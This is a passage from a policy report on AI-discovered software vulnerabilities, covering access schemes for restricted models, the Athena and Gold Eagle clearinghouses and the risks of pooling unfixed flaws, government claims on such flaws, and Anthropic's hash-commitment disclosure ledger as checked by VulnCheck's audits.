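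Each new restricted model gives those with access another head start. If the delay is again four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its measurements could not predict whether open-weight models would keep up with the latest advances. But anyone who runs an access scheme should plan for a head start of months rather than years, and a defender who waits three months for approval may lose most of the benefit.

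### The case against private selection

Four Comcast employees set out the main objections in a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, a US think tank. They argue that no AI developer can see all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on. A developer may know the large cloud companies well but overlook the supplier of a control system used in hundreds of water plants. The June expansion of Glasswing improved its coverage of power, water and healthcare, which confirms that the first group had gaps.

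A second concern is competition. If one security company can use a restricted model and its rival cannot, customers may switch to the first company even if its own staff and products are no better. Excluded companies also cannot tell whether the developer judged them too risky, thought them unimportant, or knew them less well. An AI developer that sells security products has its own interest in which security companies succeed.

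Third, the paper warns against releasing capabilities faster than defenders can use them. This supports planning access in stages, and Glasswing did expand in stages. But each stage left some groups waiting, and the later groups got little or no head start over GLM-5.3.

Small projects have the most difficulty with any of these schemes because they have few people to complete applications or run scans. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers may reach some of these projects. But the credits pay for Claude, and many projects are short of people to review and release fixes.

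### Rules for fair access

Aspen Digital's authors propose "Responsible Advanced Access", a public framework modelled on coordinated disclosure. It would answer five questions:

- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order do groups get access?
- Who brings the parties together?
- Who defines and enforces the rules?

Eligibility would depend on the harm that a disruption could cause, or on an organisation's special ability to find important flaws. Applicants could see the criteria and the process. Participants would have to handle the model securely and share what they learned.

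Anthropic and OpenAI have answered some of these questions. Both publish who can apply to their verification schemes, and Anthropic also lists the evidence it wants and how long a review should take. Glasswing's membership rules are much less clear. Sharing is the weakest point, since the revised Glasswing terms allow it but don't require it. Anthropic could require members who find a flaw in a shared component to tell the maintainer promptly, unless disclosure would endanger users.

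The paper suggests that existing US government and industry bodies could bring the parties together. These bodies would know more about American infrastructure than an AI developer does, but they have no obvious reason to prioritize a German hospital or an Indian bank over a less important American company. Employees of a large communications company wrote the paper, and their employer would probably qualify under the paper's criteria.

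The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, agrees that Glasswing's "club governance structure needs to evolve". In club governance, a private group sets its own rules and picks its own members. The Project still prefers this to having the US government choose the members. It praises Glasswing for giving the model directly to people who know their own systems and can repair them.

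The Internet Governance Project mainly criticises an executive order of 2 June 2026. Under the order's nominally voluntary scheme, an AI developer can give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before release, and the developer and government then choose "trusted partners" for early access. The group argues that this scheme would slow down defenders and expose the choice of partners to politics and lobbying. The export control directive that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports the group's concern, because the directive cut off defenders along with everyone else. But organisations also lobbied Anthropic, so leaving the choice to developers does not eliminate lobbying.

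OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments to speed up the expansion of trusted access, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. Governments could confirm which hospitals, utilities and suppliers are genuine, so that AI developers do not have to investigate each one. A national cybersecurity agency could do this for organisations in its own country, including small ones that Anthropic or OpenAI has never heard of.

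AI developers could make their access decisions fairer without waiting for a government. They could give each refused applicant a specific reason and let someone who was not involved in the first decision review it. They could also publish how many applicants they accept and refuse, by country, sector and size, and how long each group waits. Those figures would show whether small and foreign organisations get access early enough to give them a head start, without revealing any software flaws.

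## Storing and pooling information about unfixed flaws

Organisations with access to a restricted model soon build up lists of unfixed flaws, and the lists overlap because they depend on the same open-source libraries. A bank using Claude Mythos and a cloud host using GPT-5.6-Cyber may find the same flaw in the same library. The maintainer then has to read two reports if both report it, or gets none if each assumes the other will. In mid-2026, several companies and the US government set up clearinghouses to pool such findings.

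### What pooling gains and risks

The clearest gain from pooling is fewer duplicate reports. Suppose a set of libraries contains 1,000 flaws that current models can find, and five organisations each find a random 400 of them. Together they would find about 922 different flaws, or 1,000 × (1 − 0.6^5). If they reported separately, they would send 2,000 reports, more than half of them duplicates. Real lists probably overlap more, because models find some flaws much more consistently than others.

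A clearinghouse can also rank flaws from many sources and send maintainers the worst ones first. If three contributors find the same flaw within a month, attackers may find it soon too, so it should move up the list. Maintainers could agree on a pace with one contact instead of negotiating with every finder. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a well-run clearinghouse would "convert AI noise into defensive signal".

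The main risk is theft. In 2015, Mozilla said that an attacker had broken into the private part of its bug tracker with a password that an authorised user had reused on another website. The attacker read 185 restricted entries, including ten about severe flaws that Mozilla had not yet fixed, and used at least one flaw against Firefox users. In October 2025, the network equipment company F5 said that state-backed hackers had stolen source code and information about flaws it was still fixing. Moussouris suggests that attackers would rather "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" than hack more than a thousand projects and companies.

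Whether pooling increases this danger depends largely on what contributors do with their own copies. In the example of the five organisations, suppose the flaws stay unfixed for a year and each store has a 2% chance of a break-in that exposes everything in it.

| Arrangement | Average number of different flaws stolen in a year |
|---|---|
| Five separate lists | 39 |
| One pool, and contributors keep their lists | 57 |
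| One pool, and contributors delete their lists | 18 |

Even in the last case, a single break-in would expose all 922 flaws. A pool is also likely to attract more capable attackers. If the pool's risk of a break-in rose above about 4.3% a year, separate lists would be safer on average. Fixing flaws sooner helps under every arrangement.

A single clearinghouse also puts all reports in one queue. If it has too few analysts, a flaw can sit in that queue when its maintainer could be fixing it. The clearinghouse's operator can misuse the information, for instance by protecting paying customers first or by passing flaws to an agency that wants to exploit them.

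The three main designs spread these risks differently. Athena is a coalition run by Chainguard, the company that released the PHP fix early, and Gold Eagle is the US government's programme.

| | An AI developer's own store | Athena | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | The developer's researchers and models | Members that use any frontier model | AI developers, infrastructure operators and others, voluntarily |
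| Who pays | The developer | Chainguard, which sells related products | The US government |
| Who learns of a flaw before the public | The developer, its reviewers and the maintainer | Chainguard, coalition members, security partners and the maintainer | Federal agencies, engineers from industry and the vendor or maintainer |
| Likeliest cause of delay | Too few reviewers | Getting fixes back to maintainers | Too few government analysts |

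### Stores held by AI developers

The fewest people learn about unfixed flaws when each AI developer keeps its findings to itself. But a developer then cannot tell whether a rival has already found the same flaw, so this design does the least to reduce duplicates.

Anthropic may hold details of thousands of confirmed but unreported flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more about how they protect their models than about how they protect information on the flaws those models find. In May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls around the weights of its strongest model. Neither company appears to have published a comparable account of where it stores information on unfixed flaws, who can read it or when it is deleted. Six outside firms review Anthropic's findings, so people beyond its own staff also see them.

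AI developers had several security failures in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats and secret keys open to the internet. In November 2025, OpenAI said that an attacker had stolen the names and email addresses of some of its business users from Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed web traffic. Fortune reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had left unpublished drafts, including one announcing Mythos, where anyone could find them. Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems.

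No public evidence suggests that any of these incidents exposed unfixed flaws. But most began with a configuration mistake or a supplier rather than a sophisticated attack on the developer itself. A developer that sends findings to outside reviewers is vulnerable in both of these ways, however well it guards its models.

### Chainguard's Athena

Chainguard launched Athena on 16 June 2026 with founding members including the banks BNY and JPMorganChase, the technology companies Cisco, Cloudflare and Docker, and the security companies Corridor and depthfirst. Members contribute flaws they have found in open-source software through Project Glasswing and similar programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*. Athena therefore collects findings from the customers of competing AI developers, which no single developer can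 do.

Chainguard's *Athena* describes what happens to a finding:

1. A member submits it through an encrypted portal. Chainguard removes duplicates, traces when the mistake entered the code, and checks whether the newest version already fixes it.
2. Chainguard builds a corrected version of the library, which members can install for 30 days before disclosure.
3. Security companies receive details of the flaw and prepare rules to detect or block attacks.
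4. Chainguard issues a machine-readable record, and the security companies warn customers who run a vulnerable version.
5. Akrites, a separate Linux Foundation project, takes the fix to the library's maintainer and coordinates publication.

In ordinary coordinated disclosure the maintainer is told first, but Athena lets paying companies install a private fix before the maintainer receives one. Chainguard defends this order by saying that many maintainers are unreachable, exhausted or no longer involved. Its *Expanding Athena* says that only about 6% of "one major program's findings" get fixed in the original project, and estimates that even well-run disclosure might reach half of projects at best. (Chainguard doesn't name the programme, but 6% is also the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had patched by May.) The lack of responsive maintainers is a good reason to have a fallback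 for abandoned projects, but a weaker reason to give active maintainers the fix last, since they may know that it breaks something.

Akrites plans to address part of the problem by giving maintainers one trusted contact instead of a stream of overlapping reports, and by looking after important packages that no longer have a maintainer. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic and Microsoft are among its backers. Chainguard contributes money and engineers but does not run it, and argues that a fix meant for everyone should not belong to one vendor. IBM and Red Hat have started a third private effort, Lightwell, so clearinghouses may soon have to remove duplicates from one another's reports.

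Chainguard earns money from Athena indirectly, by selling the product that delivers the early fixes. This product, Chainguard Libraries, consists of the company's own builds of open-source packages. Coalition members get a fix up to 30 days before disclosure, and other Libraries customers get it on disclosure day. Organisations that buy nothing must usually wait for the original project to publish a fix, although Chainguard promises free patch files when a flaw affects only old versions. It also says that its security partners will shield hospitals and water plants that cannot patch quickly, but this helps only if a partner's products already cover their traffic or computers.

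Partners get more detail than ordinary members, but Chainguard limits what each one sees. A partner submits a description of the software it cares about, the kinds of attack it can block and how much notice it needs. A Chainguard employee checks the description by hand, and a filter then sends the partner only the flaws that match it. This is better than sending every flaw to everyone, because a careless partner can leak only what it received.

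The private fixes are harder to contain, because each one can reveal the flaw it fixes. Athena publicly listed 28 members in November, including Chainguard. If each of the other 27 had an independent 1% chance of leaking a batch of fixes, about one batch in four would leak.

The pool has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (2026) quoted Lorenc as saying at Athena's launch that it had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches for 500 projects. Three weeks later it had processed over 40,000 findings. By late November, Chainguard counted 21,175 validated zero-days, which is at most 53% of the findings processed. The rest presumably include duplicates, false alarms and unchecked findings. Chainguard's other statistics need some caution, because its July post gives the share of flaws in packages more than five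 years old as 7% in one place and 11% in another.

Lorenc expected the first disclosures about a month after the launch, but Chainguard gives their start date as 28 September, 104 days after it. The 30-day private window therefore covers only the last part of a flaw's time in the pool. By 28 September, any real, unfixed flaw among the original 20,000 findings had been in the pool longer than the 90 days that Anthropic and Project Zero then allowed.

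### What economists found about paid intermediaries

Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang's *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005) models this kind of business as a firm that pays finders for flaws and sells early protection to subscribers. It compares the firm with a body like CERT/CC, which does not pay finders and warns all users.

The firm's profit depends on how much safer subscribers are than everyone else. It can widen that gap by protecting subscribers better, or by leaking information so that attackers hit people who have not subscribed. Kannan and Telang found that, because of this incentive to leak, an unregulated firm almost always leaves society worse off than the CERT-type body does. A firm that cannot leak, or chooses not to, serves society better, and under some conditions it does so better than the CERT-type body. They also found that a publicly funded planner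 always does better than the market.

Athena matches the model in one important respect, since its members get protection that others lack. The longer a fix stays private, the more a membership is worth, so Chainguard has a commercial reason not to hurry disclosure, even if it never leaks a flaw. There is no evidence that it leaks flaws to frighten people into subscribing, and a company that did so would lose its contributors.

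The model fits AI developers less well. Anthropic gives maintainers its reports for free and earns money when people use Claude, whether or not they subscribe to early warnings. Its models find the flaws, so it does not have to pay outside finders for each one. The subscriber problem still arises when a developer's customers get protection first, as Glasswing members do when they search shared libraries. Alarm about unfixed flaws also helps sell security products to everyone, so a developer has more reason to publicise flaws than to leak them.

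In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), Sam Ransbotham, Sabyasachi Mitra and Jon Ramsey reached a more favourable result using two years of alerts from systems that watch company networks for attacks. Flaws that finders had sold through markets were less likely to be attacked than flaws disclosed in other ways, and the attacks on them were fewer and spread less widely.

The two studies are consistent. Kannan and Telang show what a paid intermediary has reason to do if nobody restrains it. The markets in the later study generally told the vendor and waited for a fix, which resembles the case in which the firm does not leak. The finding is encouraging for AI developers, which also report to the people who can make repairs. But the markets handled far fewer flaws, and attackers at the time had no AI to turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Network monitors also recognise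 mainly attacks that someone has already described, so the data would not show the quiet use of a flaw stolen from a store.

### Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse

Gold Eagle is based on an executive order rather than a law passed by Congress. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register (2026) published on 5 June, gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and to work "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order generally relies on agencies' existing powers. Gold Eagle can therefore ask companies to share or fix flaws but cannot require them to.

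*White House Launches 'Gold Eagle' AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) quotes the order, which requires the clearinghouse to find and validate flaws, prioritize repairs, distribute patches, and coordinate searches so that people do not scan the same software twice. On 14 July, the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official said that engineers from government and industry would triage and fix the flaws together, and that a system for sending flaws to the right people without leaks was still under construction.

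In August, CISA described a more modest role for Gold Eagle. Jamison reports that it screens incoming reports and removes duplicates before CISA opens a case in VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC already used to coordinate disclosures. CISA also said that Gold Eagle would supplement private efforts, not replace them. Screening reports is useful but only a small part of what the order called for.

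Chainguard publishes its members' names, but the administration has not named the companies taking part in Gold Eagle. Anthropic has said it will participate. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at launch that the government had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

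CISA planned to open VINCE-NT, its own successor to VINCE, on 17 September 2026 and to require it for all reports to CISA after 17 November. At the end of November, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* still described the launch as upcoming. VINCE would remain for reports to CERT/CC, so the government would sponsor two stores. By December 2026, the White House was also reorganising its cybersecurity staff after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or helped to fix.

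### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Moussouris gave the most detailed criticism, a month after the launch. She said coordinating searches "only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like. She thought a realistic goal was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. She also said CERT/CC had too few analysts for the programme. If so, reports could wait for weeks or months. Moving cases to CISA's own platform would shift that work to an agency that has lost staff.

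She also objected to giving the Treasury the lead. Large banks were early users of Mythos, and the Treasury knows banks well, but maintainers and researchers have worked for decades with CERT/CC, not with the Treasury. Arghire (2026) reports in *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* that FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious payments, took some systems offline in November after a cyber incident. Nothing public connects the incident to Gold Eagle, but it could make companies more reluctant to send the Treasury details of their unfixed flaws.

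Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and that the government did not need to step in. Corridor is a founding member of Athena, so he was praising a system his own company belongs to. He also made an argument that does not depend on Corridor's membership. Congress had already given this work to CISA, and he argued that restoring the agency's staff and partnerships would be better than starting again elsewhere.

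Companies may also hesitate to share flaws for legal reasons. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that a bank that submits flaws could expose itself to lawsuits or scrutiny from regulators. For example, an examiner might ask why a flaw in the bank's own code had not been fixed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from liability, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share such information. A senior official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, which was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley suggested that contracts with the programme could protect companies if the law lapsed or did not cover everything they shared.

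The experts were more hopeful about the government's role once a flaw has a fix. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a water company which of this month's patches matter most. Lorenc, whose coalition partly competes with Gold Eagle, called this "a really important role for the government". In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, said towns and small operators would benefit most because they cannot do this analysis themselves. Gold Eagle could do much of this work with flaws that already have patches, which would avoid most of the risk of storing information about unfixed ones.

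### An earlier proposal, and Europe's systems

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and five co-authors proposed a clearinghouse for AI developers two years before Gold Eagle. Unlike Gold Eagle, it would collect evidence that an AI model could do something dangerous, such as help to design a weapon or break into networks. Developers and outside testers would send in reports, some voluntarily and some as required by law. The clearinghouse would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences.

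Under that plan, the coordinator would have learned in early 2026 that Mythos Preview could write browser exploits, but not necessarily which flaws it had found. That warning would be less useful to a thief than a list of unfixed flaws, but it would also give defenders less to act on, because maintainers can only patch specific flaws. Athena and Gold Eagle start from particular flaws and mostly deal with the effects of a capability after it has arrived. The two kinds of clearinghouse would work well together, since an early warning about a model could have given CERT/CC time to hire analysts before the reports came in.

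The European Vulnerability Database, which ENISA opened in May 2025, lists flaws that are already public, whether people or AI found them, so a thief would gain little from it. The reporting platform under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more sensitive because, from 11 September 2026, manufacturers must use it to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, even if no fix exists. Manufacturers have to report an AI-found flaw there only if attackers are also exploiting it, so the platform should hold far fewer unfixed flaws than Athena does. But dozens of security experts warned in a 2023 open letter that the proposed reporting rule would give many government agencies access to unpatched flaws, and that some agencies might use them for surveillance.

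### Government claims on unfixed flaws

The experts' warning applies to any store that an intelligence agency can access. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

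US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep or disclose such flaws. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board, which weighs the danger to the public against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations, then decides whether to tell the vendor. The White House published the rules in 2017. The NSA manages the process, and the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, to which CISA belongs, sit on the board. The US intelligence community reported that the process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but did not say how many the government kept.

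An AI developer can avoid this review by reporting flaws to CISA for coordinated disclosure. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* says that flaws reported this way are not subject to the review, so agencies do not vote on keeping them secret. If the vendor does not respond, CISA may publish the flaw after 45 days.

CISA published that assurance before Gold Eagle existed. It should cover a Gold Eagle report that becomes an ordinary CISA case. It is less clear whether it covers a flaw that the clearinghouse finds with its own scans, or one that a company shares with the Treasury only for ranking. The order also gives the NSA a role in forming the clearinghouse, and the exemption prevents a formal vote but may not prevent NSA staff from reading the report. Gold Eagle's managers could settle the matter by stating that no agency may use a submitted flaw for offensive operations.

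Since September 2021, China has required any company that sells a software or network product there to report flaws in it to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The same rules forbid people to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry's system shares reports with bodies that work with China's main civilian intelligence service. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because one of the company's engineers had reported a serious flaw in Log4j to the software's maintainers before the ministry heard of it.

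These rules complicate any international pool. If a clearinghouse warns a Chinese phone maker about a flaw in a library that its phones use, the clearinghouse should expect the Chinese government to know within two days. A Chinese AI developer such as Z.ai could report a Safari flaw to Apple, but could not lawfully contribute it to Athena. Microsoft faced a similar problem with its early-warning programme for security companies. After attacks on its SharePoint software in July 2025, Microsoft investigated whether information had leaked from the programme, and then stopped sending exploit code to members in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Excluding Chinese companies would better protect the secrecy of unfixed flaws, but would leave those companies' customers without a fix on release day.

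AI developers have promised little about how governments may use the information developers share with them. OpenAI may tell governments about a flaw before it tells the public, as it did with PHP, but its policy sets no conditions on how governments use the information. Anthropic has agreed to take part in the federal clearinghouse and, according to SC Media, to give officials advance access to its threat intelligence. That term usually means information about attackers, so it may not include unfixed flaws. Either company could promise to tell the maintainer no later than it tells a government, to share flaws only for defence, and to publish a yearly count of the flaws it shared with governments.

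Such a promise would not cover flaws that agencies find themselves. CPO Magazine cites reports that the NSA and CISA have used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks, even while Anthropic was on a federal blacklist. Those networks run ordinary commercial software, so a search meant to protect them can also uncover flaws in products used outside government. Early access to new models under the June order could also give the NSA up to a month's head start on most defenders. The developer might never learn what the agency found. The equities board, which the NSA manages, would decide whether to tell the vendor.

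## Publishing records that outsiders can check

An AI developer that knows of thousands of unfixed flaws asks outsiders to trust that it reports them promptly and treats maintainers fairly. A full, dated list of the flaws would be the best evidence, but attackers could use it. The developer therefore has to publish something that outsiders can check later without giving attackers information they can use now.

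Before such records existed, outsiders had to search public code themselves. In February, Joe (2026), a contributor to an open-source security mailing list, tried to trace several flaws from an Anthropic post. The search was possible only because Anthropic had named the affected programs. Joe found code changes that appeared to fix flaws in OpenSC, cgif and Ghostscript, but the flaws seemed to have no CVE numbers. The Ghostscript change referred to a private bug report, and no release included it yet.

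### How Anthropic's ledger works

In May 2026, Anthropic began publishing a ledger of hash commitments. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a public standard that produces 128-character fingerprints. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its fingerprint, or to write a second document with the same fingerprint.

Anthropic says it first writes a file about each finding. The file describes the project, the faulty code, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. It also contains a hash of the proof of concept, so Anthropic cannot later substitute a more impressive one. The fields are always in the same order with no spaces between them, because one extra space would change the file's hash.

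Anthropic then publishes the hash and reveals more over time:

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of bug and a page with the original file |
| If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it | Only the hash and commitment date, struck through |
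| If Anthropic withdraws a finding after revealing it | The identifier and advisories, with the date of withdrawal |

Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If it edits a finding's details, the hash changes, so it marks the old entry as withdrawn and adds a new one. A withdrawn entry is therefore not always a false alarm. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate if it describes the same bug as another of its own findings.

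### A toy example

Suppose a developer finds a flaw on line 412 of a program and wants to prove later that it knew. It computes a toy hash by squaring the line number, dividing by 9,973 and keeping the remainder. The square of 412 is 169,744, which leaves a remainder of 203. The developer publishes 203 in June.

In July, after the maintainer has fixed the flaw, the developer reveals its line number, 412. Anyone can repeat the sum and get 203. If the developer claimed line 413 instead, the sum would give 1,028, and everyone would know that the claim had changed.

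This toy hash is too weak for real use. Line 9,561 also gives 203, so the developer could switch to it without anyone noticing. An attacker could also try every line number until one gave 203. Even SHA-3-512 would not prevent such guessing if the file contained only a project's name. The long descriptions and exact times in Anthropic's files make guessing a whole file impractical.

To check a real entry, a reader downloads the file from the finding's page, computes its SHA-3-512 hash with a free tool such as OpenSSL, and compares the result with the ledger.

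### What a hash cannot prove

A match proves that Anthropic has not changed the file since it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious, because anyone can also hash a description of a flaw that does not exist.

The ledger also does not prove when Anthropic found a flaw. In May, Anthropic said on its dashboard that the ledger could be used to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date." By November, it had removed that claim and warned instead that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash.

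The warning is correct because an outsider can rely only on the day someone outside Anthropic first saw the hash. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, sometimes months apart, so the two dates can differ by months. It could easily solve this by sending new hashes to an independent timestamping service every day.

Completeness is a bigger problem, because nobody can check a finding that Anthropic leaves out. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* said that Anthropic published a hash "immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated a finding. But in May, Coopersmith counted at most 1,611 entries, only 15 more than the number of flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic still planned to report another 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity at the time, so at least 812 of them were missing from the ledger.

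On 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries. Subtracting those that had been reported, withdrawn or marked as duplicates leaves about 189 for findings that maintainers had not yet received. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was holding any others.

Some entries may also stay sealed forever. By November, Anthropic had marked 2,073 entries, or 28% of the ledger, as withdrawn or duplicate. Where it did so before revealing the finding, the public sees only a hash. An outside auditor could privately examine a random sample of these sealed entries. If 5% of them were wrongly marked, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

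### VulnCheck's audits

The security company VulnCheck has done the most persistent outside checking. Its researcher Patrick Garrity began by searching every CVE record for the word "Anthropic". On 15 April 2026, VulnCheck reported 75 matches, of which 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or connected products. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them, and 28 of those were for flaws in Firefox. VulnCheck could tie only one record, for a flaw in FreeBSD, to Project Glasswing.

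Counting CVE records was a useful check on a programme that had announced thousands of serious flaws a week earlier, but the count was bound to be low because most of the flaws were still private and some fixed flaws never get a CVE number. VulnCheck listed the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw as awaiting a patch, although OpenBSD had published one three weeks earlier without a CVE number.

In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity reported on 9 June that the ledger showed 27 fixed findings, compared with 88 advisories announced on the dashboard. Only 14 of the 27 had a CVE number in the ledger, though all 27 had one elsewhere. The FreeBSD flaw was missing, but Anthropic has since added it. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic disclosing them, and another 168 would reach it within a month.

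In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) also counted the flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and found 18 by September. These cases are direct evidence that a slow report burdens maintainers, who gain nothing from the report and have to spend time recognising a problem they have already fixed.

The September review also compared severity ratings. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way, among flaws for which the ledger listed both ratings. The outside firms' ratings were much closer to Claude's. By November, they matched for 88% of the 1,868 findings that Anthropic compared. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not know about. But Anthropic pays the firms, so the maintainers' ratings are the more independent check.

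### Counts that do not match

Garrity found in September that Anthropic's three public lists disagreed. The main ledger contained 82 CVE numbers and the separate CVE list 70. For GitHub advisories, the figures were 77 and 49. The largest mismatch was in the number of fixes, and it had grown by November:

| | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
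| Fixed, according to the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn in the ledger | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates in the ledger | 2 | 1,654 |
| Reviewed by a firm but not confirmed | 432 | 367 |

Part of the gap between 629 and 217 probably comes from the delay before Anthropic publishes details. The dashboard counts a patch as soon as Anthropic knows about it. A finding appears in the ledger only when its window closes, and Anthropic usually waited 45 days after a patch before giving full details. A flaw that a maintainer patched in October could be counted on the dashboard but not yet appear in the ledger.

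That wait cannot explain the whole gap. All 421 patches in the August figure were more than two months old by 2 November. If Anthropic had revealed each one after 45 days, the ledger would have listed at least 421 fixed findings, 204 more than it did. Some findings may still have been within their 90-day window, and Anthropic can extend the wait for widely used software. Anthropic may also have been slow to publish, as it was with the overdue reports it announced in November. It defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so its definitions do not settle what caused the gap.

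The better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired is probably 629, but the number an outsider can check is closer to 217, because most of the other patched findings still have no public name.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the lower figure as the number of repairs and concludes that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months. The dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period. Fixing had continued, but the publication of fixed findings had nearly stopped.

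Anthropic's duplicate label means that it had found the same bug twice itself, so VulnCheck is also wrong to read the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The jump is still a serious failure, because many of the duplicates had gone to maintainers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who requested them. By 2 November, its count of direct reports was 3,225. The drop roughly equals the number of new duplicates and withdrawals, so perhaps a third of the unverified reports should never have been sent.

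The last row of the table is harder to explain, because the number of findings the firms had reviewed without confirming fell by 65 between the two dates, even though they reviewed 1,368 more. This fall helped raise the true positive rate from 91.4% to 94.2%. Anthropic may have removed some rejected findings, or the firms may have changed their minds. Anthropic publishes a list of changes between updates, but the list does not include this one.

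VulnCheck makes mistakes too. In its April article, it reports ten records from outside collaborations, but the table shows nine. Its November article gives the number of duplicates as 1,654 in the text and 1,670 in a table. Still, VulnCheck's independent list has 442 CVE records traceable to Anthropic, compared with Anthropic's own count of 230. The list is broader because it also draws on Linux kernel changes and on advisories that Garrity reads by hand. It includes two flaws that attackers have exploited. Only one of them, in the publishing software Ghost, was on the dashboard's public CVE list in November.

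### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI does not appear to publish a ledger. Under its outbound policy, a security programme manager keeps records of its reports, but OpenAI does not promise to make them public. It does publish announcements about particular projects. When it launched Patch the Planet, OpenAI said the programme had found "hundreds" of security issues and merged "dozens" of patches. On the same day, its partner Trail of Bits put the number of merged patches at 37 and named many of the projects.

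Some of OpenAI's announcements are more specific. *Codex Security now in research preview* names several projects that received reports, including OpenSSH and PHP, and says that 14 flaws had CVE numbers. In November, *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single search of the Linux kernel. OpenAI's system confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and wrote a patch for each. The search cost $1.2 million at list prices, or about $1,270 per flaw. An announcement like this can explain a method better than a dashboard can, but OpenAI chooses which searches to describe, and readers do not learn about searches that went badly or reports that maintainers rejected.

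Credits in CVE records offer a partial check, because the body that issues the CVE number writes the record. OpenAI's policy is to be credited as "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark". But CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, a search page from Luxembourg's computer incident centre, lists 27 differently worded credits that mention OpenAI, and none of the ten most common uses that exact wording. One researcher appears under two versions of her name, and one credit names only a model. The ten most common credits have 107 mentions in total, but this is not a count of flaws, because some advisories may credit more than one party. A standard identifier for each AI developer would make such searches much more reliable.

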